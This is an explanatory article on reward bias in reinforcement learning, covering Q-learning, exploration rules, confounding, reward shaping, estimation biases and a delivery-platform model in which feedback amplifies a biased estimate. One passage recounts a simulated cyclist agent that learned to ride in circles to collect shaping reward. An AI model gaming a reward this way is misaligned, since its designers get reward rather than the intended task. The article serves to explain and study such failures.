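# Reward bias in reinforcement learning from observed data, and why standard exploration does not correct it

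## What does a reinforcement learner learn from, and when is its reward biased?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, uses numerical rewards to learn how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a reward, and gradually shifts towards decisions that were followed by high rewards, without being shown the right decision. Companies use such methods to pick advertisements and recommendations, and medical researchers have applied them to hospital records to look for better treatment rules.

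In many of these uses the reward stands in for something harder to measure. A delivery company cares about its profit over many years, but the data it has each month are delivery times, short-term profit and customer ratings. If the gap between the measured reward and the real benefit averages out to zero, the agent only needs more data. Reward bias is a gap that depends systematically on the situation or the decision. It makes the agent learn wrong values, and more data of the same kind only makes those wrong values more precise. Economists know this problem as endogeneity, their term for any correlation between an explanatory variable and the error in the outcome.

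### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, such as a patient's latest test results, and takes an action a, such as prescribing a drug. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The true reward, r(s,a), is the average benefit the decision-maker cares about when the agent takes action a in state s.

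Because decisions have delayed consequences, the agent tries to maximise a sum of rewards over time, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

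A value function is the average of this sum from a given starting point. There are two versions, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides:

V_π(s) = E[ G | start in s, then follow π ]

Q_π(s,a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

V measures how good a situation is, which does not yet settle what to do in it. Q does, since the agent can compare the actions open to it in state s and take the one with the highest value. The Q-function of the best possible policy, written Q⋆, satisfies the Bellman equation:

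Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′,a′) ]

In words, an action is worth what it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow from wherever it leads.

An agent that knew r and P could solve this equation directly. Usually it knows neither, and has to work from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table of value estimates Q(s,a) and corrects one entry after each step:

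Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here R is the number the agent has just received, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, interpret the updated value as a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one, which is R plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the old estimate is 10, R is 2, the best next action has an estimated value of 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The fresh estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and the update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards it, to 10.28.

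A table becomes unwieldy when there are many states, or when states and actions are continuous quantities. The agent can then describe each state and action by a short list of features φ(s,a), such as s, a and their product, and estimate one weight per feature. The value estimate is the weighted sum φ(s,a)ᵀθ, and the update changes the weights θ:

θ ← θ + α [ R + γ max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ] φ(s,a)

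The bracket is the same correction as before. Multiplying it by φ(s,a) assigns the correction to the features that were present.

In some problems the action does not affect the next state. For example, the designers of a website that picks a banner for each visitor may assume that the choice does not change who visits next. The problem then reduces to learning r(s,a) for one step at a time. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, with the state as the context. Without any context, it is a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine.

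### Exploration

An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best may never discover that another is better, because it stops collecting evidence about the others. Exploration means choosing actions that currently look worse to learn what rewards they bring. Three rules for doing this appear often in the literature.

The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks one at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent picks the one with the lower estimate 5% of the time, whether it has tried that action twice or ten thousand times.

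Upper confidence bound rules do take account of how often the agent has tried each action. They add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimate and take the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, N(s,a) is the number of times the agent chose action a there, and C sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose C = 1 and the agent has two actions. The first has an estimate of 0.5 after 100 trials, so its estimate plus bonus is about 0.72. The second has an estimate of 0.4 after 4 trials, for a total of about 1.48, so the agent tries it next. An action's bonus shrinks as its count grows, and eventually the agent's choice depends mainly on the estimates.

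Thompson sampling uses chance more selectively than epsilon-greedy. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the average reward of each action. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) defines the method as selecting an action according to the probability that it is the best one. In practice, the agent draws one plausible value for each action from its distribution and takes the action with the highest value, as the textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains. An action with one success in two trials has a wide distribution, so its value will sometimes be the highest. An action with 300 successes in 1,000 trials has a narrow distribution around 0.3, so its value will rarely exceed that of a clearly better action.

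All three rules direct effort towards learning the average number that follows each action, on the assumption that this average is the right quantity to learn.

### Noise and bias in the measured reward

The number the agent receives is the measured reward:

R = r(s,a) + e

where e is the error. What matters is the average of the error for each state and action, which is the reward bias:

b(s,a) = E[ e | s,a ]

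*On Training in Imagination* (2026) defines a biased reward as the true reward r(s,a) plus a function b(s,a) of state and action. If b(s,a) is zero for every state and action, any error is pure noise, which averages out even if it is large or varies between states. With a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 independent measurements typically misses the true reward by about 0.01. But a bias of 0.3 remains 0.3 however many measurements are averaged. The agent is in effect learning the rewards of a different problem, where action a in state s gives a reward of r(s,a) + b(s,a).

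Standard methods assume that the bias is zero. Li and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee, that the agent's policy approaches the best one in the long run, depends on this assumption. For tabular Q-learning, the guarantee also has a separate condition, which exploration helps meet, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### Where the bias comes from

Response error is reward bias that the action itself causes. For example, delivery platforms pay riders bonuses that depend partly on customer ratings. Li and colleagues describe how, when these bonuses are strong, riders may press customers for good ratings, and customers who leave five stars may be dissatisfied and order less later. The stronger the incentive, the wider the gap between the rating and the satisfaction it should reflect. Unrecorded harm has the same effect. If strong incentives make riders take risks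 in traffic and the company does not count accidents, the measured reward overstates the benefit of strong incentives in particular. Because the action causes the bias, it remains even when the company chooses the action at random.

A learner can misjudge an action when an unrecorded factor, called a confounder, influences both the action and the reward. Suppose doctors give an aggressive treatment mainly to the sickest patients, and the database doesn't record how sick they were. Patients on the aggressive treatment die more often, so a learner that sees only treatments and deaths will underrate the treatment. The confounder here is illness severity. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give an example from driving. Bad road conditions that no sensor logged make drivers brake and also make accidents more likely,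 so braking can look dangerous.

The omitted factor can also be correlated with the state rather than the action. Suppose a website records each visitor's age to learn how age affects clicks on its banners. Consumers click more when they are in an optimistic mood, which the site does not record, and the site happens to attract more older visitors in those periods. The site then attributes to age some of the clicks that mood produced. Economists call age an endogenous covariate in this case, a covariate being any recorded trait used in the prediction. The guarantees for bandit methods that predict rewards as a weighted sum of covariates assume that no covariate is endogenous, and Zhang, Chen and Singh (2022), in *Causal Bandits*, argue that economic data very often violate this assumption.

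Whether the website's estimate is biased depends on what the estimate is for. If the relationship between age and mood stayed the same, the inflated figure would still correctly forecast clicks from older visitors. But it overstates what age itself contributes to those clicks, and the forecast would become inaccurate if the relationship changed. Calling a reward biased therefore requires deciding what counts as the true reward.

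### The reward seen and the reward imposed

Confounding is easy to miss because every entry in the records may be accurate. The error is to treat the average reward among cases where somebody chose an action as the average that would follow if the action were imposed on everyone. Causal researchers write the first average as E[R | s,a] and the second as E[R | s,do(a)], where "do" means that an intervention sets the action and overrides whatever normally determines it.

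Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, construct a clinic in which the two averages rank the treatments in opposite order. Patients' ages run evenly from 0 to 1 on a rescaled axis, and the learner cannot see them. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, those at 0.8 and above, and treatment 1 to everybody else. Under treatment 0 a patient recovers if younger than 0.4. Treatment 1 is worse, with a cut-off of 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is some number between 0 and 0.4. With Δ = 0.1 the figures are:

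| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate among patients who received it | 0 | 0.375 |
| Recovery rate if all patients received it | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Reward bias in the records | −0.40 | +0.075 |

The better treatment goes only to patients too old to recover under either one, so none of the patients who receive it recover. All the patients who had a chance of recovering get the worse treatment. The reversal occurs for any Δ in the range, not just 0.1. The observed rates are 0 for the better treatment and 0.5 − 1.25Δ for the worse one, while the imposed rates are 0.4 and 0.4 − Δ. An unlimited number of patients would produce these same rates, so the reversal is not due to small samples.

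The two kinds of average also make it possible to split the reward bias into parts:

b(s,a) = { E[R | s,a] − E[R | s,do(a)] } + { E[R | s,do(a)] − r(s,a) }

The left bracket is confounding, the difference between observing an action and imposing it. The right bracket is the error that remains when the action is imposed, including both response error and the error from an endogenous covariate. In the clinic, the right bracket is zero because recovery is exactly what the physicians care about and the records report it correctly. For the riders' ratings, the right bracket is the one that matters, because a company that imposed strong incentives on randomly chosen riders would still collect inflated ratings from them.

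### Fixed records and data of the agent's own making

How much confounding to expect depends on who chose the actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to find a good policy from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past cases, without trying anything out. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, chose the actions in those records. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the risk of confounding to the learner's lack of control over those choices, because the behaviour policy may have responded to things the records omit. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment partly from how the patient looks, which the records may not describe. Liao and colleagues also note that fixed records may contain few or no examples of the actions a better policy would take. This leaves the agent uncertain about those actions, which is a separate problem from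 confounding, which can make the agent wrong even about common actions.

An online agent acts for itself and learns from the results. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) defines confounders as unobserved common causes of the agent's actions and other variables in the environment. If the agent chooses using only the recorded state and its own random draws, no hidden factor affects its choice within a given state. The average reward observed after an action then equals the average reward if that action were imposed. This holds only if the analysis includes everything the policy responded to. Acting online leaves the right bracket unchanged, so the agent can still learn from inflated ratings or from a covariate that carries the effect of an unrecorded mood.

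In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts econometricians with reinforcement learning researchers. Econometricians mostly work with data in which people's choices correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome, and their first concern is whether the data can identify an effect at all. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator in which they could try any action millions of times. Many business applications fit neither pattern. A bank that updates its lending rule from repayments sees repayments only on the loans its earlier rule approved. Similarly, the manager in Li and colleagues' account of a delivery platform uses past data to estimate the effect of stronger incentives, then sets the incentives under which the next data are generated.

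## How does a reward error enter the value estimates, and when does it change the decision?

A Q-learner adds each measured reward to the discounted value of what follows, regardless of who chose the actions in the data. A biased reward therefore distorts the estimated value of the action that earned it and of every earlier action that leads to it.

### How the error travels backwards

The effect is easiest to calculate for a fixed policy π. With the true rewards, its values satisfy

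Q_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q_π(s′,a′) ]

where a′ is the action that π takes in the next state. An agent with unlimited data but biased rewards solves the same equation with r + b in place of r. Let B_π(s,a) be the value it arrives at minus the true value. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels r and leaves

B_π(s,a) = b(s,a) + γ E[ B_π(s′,a′) ]

So the error in an action's value is the bias in its own reward plus the discounted error in the value of the next action. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

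B_π(s,a) = E[ b(s₀,a₀) + γ b(s₁,a₁) + γ² b(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a

This is the formula for a value function with bias in place of reward. Biases of opposite sign at different steps can cancel, and bias in a state the policy never reaches contributes nothing. For the same reason, the error bound in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) includes reward errors only in the situations the policy encounters.

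If b_max is the size of the largest bias, the error in a value is at most b_max (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals b_max/(1 − γ). *RIME* (2024) proves the same bound for agents that learn their reward function from people's unreliable preferences. The error can be ten times the largest bias at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times at γ = 0.99. It reaches this bound only if the bias has size b_max and the same sign at every step.

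*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) uses the same recursion to show that the largest value error also has a lower limit of b_max/(1 + γ), which is a little over half of b_max at γ = 0.9. Cancellation can therefore make some of the values correct, but not all of them.

Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions instead of following a fixed policy, so the exact sum no longer applies once the bias changes later choices. The upper bound still holds, because if several numbers each change by at most some amount, their maximum also changes by at most that amount.

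### A wrong decision where the rewards are right

An agent in state X can stop, which pays 1, or go on, which pays 0 and leads to state Y. In Y it has only one action, which truly pays 1 and ends the episode, but the measured reward there is 1.3. Both rewards in X are measured correctly. With γ = 0.9 the values in X are:

| | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Go on | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 |

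The agent goes on and gets 0.9 when it could have had 1. If all its estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, it learns this mistake in two trips. On the first trip it still values Y at 0, so its estimate for going on stays at 0. It then reaches Y and records 1.3. On the second trip it updates the value of going on to 1.17, and further trips don't change that value. The agent makes the wrong decision in X, but an audit of the rewards there would find no error.

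The decision changes because the bias outweighs the true difference between the actions. Let a⋆ be the best action in a state, a some other action, and B(s,a) the estimated value minus the true one. The agent prefers the worse action when

B(s,a) − B(s,a⋆) > Q⋆(s,a⋆) − Q⋆(s,a)

In X, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.1. A bias of 0.1 in Y would have raised the estimate for going on to only 0.99, so the agent would still have stopped. The decision changes only when the bias exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

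Smaller biases can have the same effect if there are enough of them. Suppose a chain of ten states replaces Y, the true value of going on stays at 0.9, and each reward in the chain is 0.02 too high. The estimated value of going on is then about 0.117 too high, which is again more than the gap.

Because no value is off by more than b_max/(1 − γ), the bias cannot change a decision when the true gap exceeds twice that amount. In the example, this guarantee requires a gap of 6, sixty times the actual one. Knowing only the size of the largest bias therefore helps little. Where the bias is and which actions lead to it matter more.

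### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

The agent compares actions within one state at a time, so an error that shifts all their values equally doesn't change which one it chooses. For example, adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends shifts all discounted values by c/(1 − γ) (*Reward Centering*, 2024). With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, every estimate is 30 too high, but the actions are still ranked correctly in every state.

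A constant reward error can change the decision when episodes vary in length, because longer episodes include it more times. If the measured reward in the X–Y example is 0.3 too high at every step, stopping appears to be worth 1.3 and going on appears to be worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47, so the agent makes the same mistake as before and goes on. If the extra 0.3 continued forever after the episode ended, both values would rise by 3, to 4 for stopping and 3.9 for going on, and the agent would correctly stop.

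*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this problem for rewards learned from people's preferences, which leave the constant undetermined. One of its solutions is to treat every finished episode as continuing forever with a reward of 0.

A test environment in *DERAIL* (2020) reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or leave early for a third that ends the episode. It should stay if every step gives a reward of +1 and leave if every step gives −1.

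The same thing happens in less artificial tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments with agents that learn a reward from an expert's behaviour. When the reward function could only output positive values, the agents did not learn the task in any environment and ran their episodes to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment where episodes could end in other ways, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than neutral rewards did.

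A much larger family of harmless errors comes from research on reward shaping, the practice of adding artificial rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered extra rewards of the form

F(s,s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns any number to each state. They proved that such terms never change the best policy. Along any path, each potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, work through the proof and show that the shaped value is Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every policy. All actions in s shift by the same amount.

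The example shows this if Y is measured correctly again and has a potential of 2, with 0 everywhere else. The reward for going on then rises from 0 to 1.8, and the reward in Y falls from 1 to −1. The value of going on is still 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. These errors are at least six times as large as the bias of 0.3, but they do not change the decision.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) explains the result another way. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. Tabular Q-learning reaches the same values from any initial estimates, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

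The cancellation depends on the agent later losing the shaping reward it gained. Klassen describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Potentials must also be zero where an episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that researchers often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, and the agent may then keep the potential of its last state.

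Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can make the agent's policy worse, unless one assumes something more about the environment. With a known environment one can be more exact. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that the biased rewards have the same best actions as the true ones if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

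r(s,a) + b(s,a) + γ E[ Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the truly best actions and no others. Ψ plays the role of the new value function. A bias of 0.1 in Y passes this test, with Ψ(X) = 1 and Ψ(Y) = 1.1, although it isn't potential-based. A bias of 0.3 fails.

There is no general reason to expect real measurement errors to fall into the harmless classes. For example, when strong incentives inflate the riders' ratings, the company's later data may contain nothing to offset the excess.

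### How shared features spread the error

With a table of values, a bias affects only its own entry and the entries from which the agent can reach it. A linear value function has no such limits, because every estimate uses the same few weights. The learning rule adjusts these weights until the average correction is zero. Li and colleagues show that biased rewards add a term to this condition:

E[ ( r(s,a) + γ max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ) φ(s,a) ] + E[ e φ(s,a) ] = 0

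Here the averages are taken over the states and actions in the data. The extra term is zero if the reward error is pure noise, which averages to zero in every situation. Bias usually makes the term nonzero, so the weights converge to different values, if they converge at all, since linear Q-learning can diverge even with correct rewards. Li and colleagues propose a corrected learning rule that uses instruments to remove this term.

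For a fixed policy whose true values the features can represent exactly, the resulting error in the weights is

A⁻¹ E[ e φ(s,a) ], where A = E[ φ(s,a) ( φ(s,a) − γ φ(s′,a′) )ᵀ ]

A one-step problem with a single weight θ illustrates this. A platform has tried incentives of strength x = 1 and x = 2 equally often, and the true reward equals x. The measured reward is correct for the weak incentive but is 2.3 instead of 2 for the strong one. The learner estimates the reward as θx, so the correct value of θ is 1. The extra term is the average of e times x, which is 0.3, and A is the average of x², which is 2.5. The learned weight is therefore too high by 0.3/2.5 = 0.12.

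| Incentive strength | True reward | Bias in the measured reward | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 5 (never tried) | 5 | no data | 0.60 |

The learner overrates the weak incentive, even though every measurement of it was correct. Its largest error is for an incentive nobody has tried, and is twice as large as any error in the data. The shared weight sometimes helps, though. For example, biases of 0.2 for the weak incentive and −0.1 for the strong one would make the extra term zero, so the weight would be correct.

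With shared weights, the error also depends on how often each situation occurs in the data. If 90% of the data came from the strong incentive, the weight would be too high by about 0.15 instead of 0.12. A policy that changes the mix of data therefore changes the errors, which is one way reinforcement bias can arise. In a table, the long-run error for a given action in a one-step problem is b(s,a) however often the agent tries it.

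### Biases that noise alone can produce

Value estimates can also be systematically wrong when b(s,a) is zero everywhere. Two well-known errors of this kind are easy to confuse with reward bias because they too shift the values in a predictable direction.

Maximisation bias comes from the maximum in the Q-learning update. If several actions are equally good and the agent has noisy estimates of their values, the highest estimate probably belongs to an action whose value the agent has overestimated by chance. The maximum of the estimates is therefore higher, on average, than the true maximum.

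Q-learning can greatly overestimate the value of actions. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt applied it to roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away. Almost every one-dollar bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best decision is to walk away. After 100,000 updates of every action, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate that fell in proportion to the number of updates, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. All bets lead back to the same state, so later updates kept using that state's overestimated maximum value.

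Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, derive the size of the bias in a single update for M next actions of equal true value, when the errors in their estimates are uniformly distributed:

γ √(3σ²/n) (M − 1)/(M + 1)

Here σ² is the variance of one sample and n is the number of samples per action. With ten actions, σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is about 0.40 after 10 samples per action, 0.13 after 100 and 0.013 after 10,000. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) gives an upper bound that holds without assuming the uniform distribution. This bound depends on the variances of the sample averages and also falls to zero as the samples accumulate.

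The other error is adaptive-sampling bias, which lowers the averages. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example with two actions that each succeed or fail. The agent tries each action once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, choosing action 1 if they tie. Suppose both have a true success rate of 0.5. If action 1 succeeds at first, it always gets the extra trial, and its expected average falls from 1 to 0.75. If it fails, it gets the extra trial only half the time, so its expected average rises only from 0 to 0.125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected average overall is 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the true rate.

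An action's average observed reward can be biased downward because an agent tends to return to actions that were lucky, and the new data bring their averages back down. It neglects the unlucky ones, so their averages stay low. Nie and colleagues prove that this bias is never positive under two conditions. Raising an action's average must not make the agent less likely to choose it, and when the agent passes over an action, that action's results must not affect its choice among the others. Epsilon-greedy and a common upper confidence bound rule meet both conditions.

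The estimate for any particular action is too low on average across runs, which is consistent with maximisation bias. The action that currently looks best is likely to be overrated, but which action that is varies from run to run.

More data removes this error too, but only if the agent keeps trying the affected action. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias under epsilon-greedy was essentially zero after many rounds. A purely greedy agent could abandon an action after a few bad results, and its bias with two actions was still −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows more generally that an action's average converges to its true mean if the number of times the agent tries it grows without limit.

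An action's average reward can stay wrong even when its expected number of trials grows without limit. In one of the paper's examples, a rule tries an action once and abandons it forever if the result is extreme, which happens in, say, 5% of runs. The other runs keep the expected number growing, but in those 5% the average never moves from its extreme first value.

Enough data removes both errors, because they come from averages that have not yet reached their long-run means, but it does not remove reward bias, which shifts the means themselves.

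| Source of error | Usual direction | Effect of more data, with a table of values |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation bias | Upwards | Shrinks to zero if the agent keeps trying every action |
| Adaptive-sampling bias | Downwards | Shrinks to zero if the agent keeps trying every action |
| Reward bias | Either | The estimate settles at r + b, plus any bias from later steps |

Maximisation bias can take a long time to disappear, as the roulette example shows, and with neural networks it may never do so. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) notes that updates built on other imperfect estimates can lead to overestimation that lasts throughout training. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, found severe overestimation with a neural network even in a pole-balancing task whose rewards contained no noise.

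Methods that reduce the effect of noise do not correct reward bias. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that ordinary Q-learning overestimated the value of the starting state by 14.43. With a running average of the rewards, it underestimated that value by 1.42. But averaging biased rewards does not remove the bias. Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables of value estimates. It uses one to select the next action and the other to value it, so an estimate that is too high by chance in one table doesn't also inflate the value. In the X–Y example, however, both tables would learn that Y is worth 1.3, and the agent would still go on from X.

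## Why does the bias grow when the agent learns from data its own decisions produced?

When weights are shared, the mix of data affects the error, and the decisions of an agent that learns while it acts determine that mix. A biased estimate can therefore lead the agent to collect data that make the next estimate more biased. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement bias and demonstrate it with a small model of the delivery platform.

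### The delivery platform

The state S is the platform's number of monthly active users, and the action A is the strength of the riders' incentives. The true reward is

r(S,A) = θ⋆SA − A²/2

The first term is long-run profit, where θ⋆ measures the true effectiveness of incentives. The second term is the cost of the incentives' side effects. In the simplest version of the model, incentives do not affect the number of users next month, so the platform only has to maximise each month's reward. The best policy is then A = θ⋆S.

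The platform does not know θ⋆. Its measured reward is too high by βA² on average, with β > 0, so stronger incentives inflate ratings more.

Suppose the platform follows some policy A = θS for a long time and then uses the records to estimate θ⋆. It knows the cost A²/2, so it adds this back to the measured reward and regresses the result on SA. On average,

R + A²/2 = θ⋆SA + βA²

Under this policy, A² equals θSA, so the right-hand side becomes (θ⋆ + βθ)SA and the regression estimate settles at θ⋆ + βθ. In these data the inflation is exactly proportional to the real effect of incentives, so the regression can't separate the two. Random variation in the incentives would break this proportionality, but the ratings would still be inflated.

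The size of the bias, βθ, depends on the policy that generated the data. With θ⋆ = 0.25 and β = 0.3, even a platform that started with the best policy, θ = 0.25, would estimate 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325. The manager would conclude that incentives were too weak and raise them to A = 0.325S. Riders would then inflate the ratings more, raising the next estimate to 0.3475. The following estimates would be 0.3543 and 0.3563, and the sequence would converge to 0.3571.

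In general, each round multiplies the previous increase by β, so the estimate approaches

θ⋆(1 + β + β² + …) = θ⋆/(1 − β)

Li and colleagues compare the growth in bias to the multiplier effect in macroeconomics, where one person's extra spending becomes someone else's income and leads to more spending.

The limit is a fixed point, where the estimate from the data equals the value that guides the policy, θ = θ⋆ + βθ. It does not depend on the starting policy. A platform that began with overly generous incentives, θ = 1, would cut them to 0.55, then 0.415, and also end at 0.357. At that point the manager has no obvious reason to doubt the estimate, because it has stopped changing and the fitted model correctly predicts the average measured reward in every state.

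The total bias at the fixed point is 0.107. Of this, 0.075 would be present even in data from the best policy, and the feedback adds the other 0.032. Li and colleagues call the whole 0.107 reinforcement bias in this example, although their general definition covers only the part that feedback adds. The table shows the split for three values of β, and how much of the best attainable true reward the platform loses.

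| β | Bias in data from the best policy | Added by feedback | Total bias | Share of true reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 100% |

The loss grows with the square of the bias, so modest feedback can cause a large loss. At β = 0.3, feedback makes the bias 43% larger, which doubles the loss from 9% to 18%. At β = 0.5, the incentives are twice as strong as they should be, and their side effects cancel the entire profit.

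At β = 0.3, moving from the best policy to the fixed point lowers the average true reward by 18% but raises the average measured reward by 28%, so a manager who watched only the measured reward would think the policy had improved.

The fixed point grows quickly as β approaches 1. At β = 0.9, the platform ends up with incentives ten times as strong as the best ones. At β = 1 there is no fixed point, because every round adds 0.25 to the estimate, giving 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and so on. Above 1, each increase is larger than the last. The formula θ⋆/(1 − β) then gives a negative fixed point, and the estimates move away from it. A real platform would run out of money, or the simple formula for the error would stop being accurate, before the estimates could grow without limit.

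### When incentives also bring in users

In the fuller version of the model, stronger incentives improve the service and so attract users:

S′ = c₁S + c₂A + noise

Li and colleagues calculate the total bias numerically for θ⋆ = 0.25, c₁ = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. Some of their results are:

| β | c₂ = 0 | c₂ = 0.2 | c₂ = 0.4 | c₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0278 | 0.0280 | 0.0285 | 0.0295 |
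| 0.3 | 0.1071 | 0.1084 | 0.1124 | 0.1198 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2572 | 0.2835 | 0.3620 |

The bias rises with c₂ in every row. Between the first and last columns, it grows by 6% at β = 0.1 and by 45%, from 0.250 to 0.362, at β = 0.5. This is likely because the inflated estimate leads the platform to overrate both what incentives earn from today's users and the value of the future users they attract, which gives it a further reason to strengthen incentives. These calculations use one set of parameters, and Li and colleagues conclude only that dependence between periods may amplify the bias.

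### When the feedback shrinks the bias

Feedback does not always make things worse. Let f(θ) be the long-run estimate from data that policy θ produced, and let θ̂ be the fixed point, where f(θ̂) = θ̂. The total bias is then

θ̂ − θ⋆ = { f(θ⋆) − θ⋆ } + { f(θ̂) − f(θ⋆) }

The left bracket is the bias in data from the best policy, and the right bracket is the effect of feedback. The feedback adds to the original bias only if the two brackets have the same sign.

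Suppose strong incentives annoy customers into giving unfairly low ratings, so that β = −0.3. Data from the best policy would then give an estimate that is 0.075 too low. The platform would respond by weakening its incentives, which would reduce the error in the ratings. The estimate would end up only 0.058 too low.

Li and colleagues also consider an error of βS², which depends on the number of users but not on the incentives. The long-run estimate is then θ⋆ + β/θ. With θ⋆ = 0.25 and β = 0.3, data from the best policy would give a bias of 1.2. But the stronger incentives that follow make SA larger relative to the error, so feedback reduces the bias by almost two thirds, and it settles at 0.437.

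This second error is the same for every action in a given state, so it would not mislead a learner that kept a separate estimate for each action. It does harm here because the regression's only explanatory variable is SA, so the extra reward is attributed to incentives.

In the original example the bias grows because a higher estimate leads to stronger incentives, and stronger incentives are where the measurement is worst.

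### Beliefs that select their own evidence

The delivery platform receives a reward for every decision it evaluates. In many other problems, an agent sees the result of an option only when it chooses that option. A bank, for example, sees repayments only on the loans it approved. A wrong belief can therefore also lead the agent to avoid the options whose results would correct that belief. Li and colleagues describe self-fulfilling bias as a form of selection bias that arises this way in contextual bandits.

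The simplest case has two actions. The safe one pays a known amount c. The risky one truly pays αv, where v is a covariate that the agent observes before choosing, and α is an unknown positive number. An agent that knew α would take the risky action whenever v exceeded c/α. In practice it estimates α by an ordinary regression on the rewards from the risky action. If the estimate settles at α̂, the agent takes the risky action only when v > c/α̂, so these are the only cases in its data. The estimate must therefore satisfy

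α̂ = α + Cov(v, e | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂)

where e is the error in the measured reward. The estimate appears on both sides because it determines the sample from which the agent calculates it. Self-fulfilling bias is the difference between this bias and the ordinary regression bias, Cov(v,e)/Var(v).

On the website with the banners, visitors' age is correlated with their unrecorded mood. If the site picked banners at random, the choice of banner would have nothing to do with mood. Once it picks them by age, the banner is correlated with mood too, and the site may credit the banner with clicks that mood produced. In regression terms, let D equal 1 when the agent takes the risky action and 0 otherwise. The measured reward is

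R = c + αvD − cD + e

When the choice is random, only vD is correlated with the error. When the choice depends on v, D is usually correlated with the error too, so there are two endogenous variables instead of one. Economists have called this endogeneity spillover.

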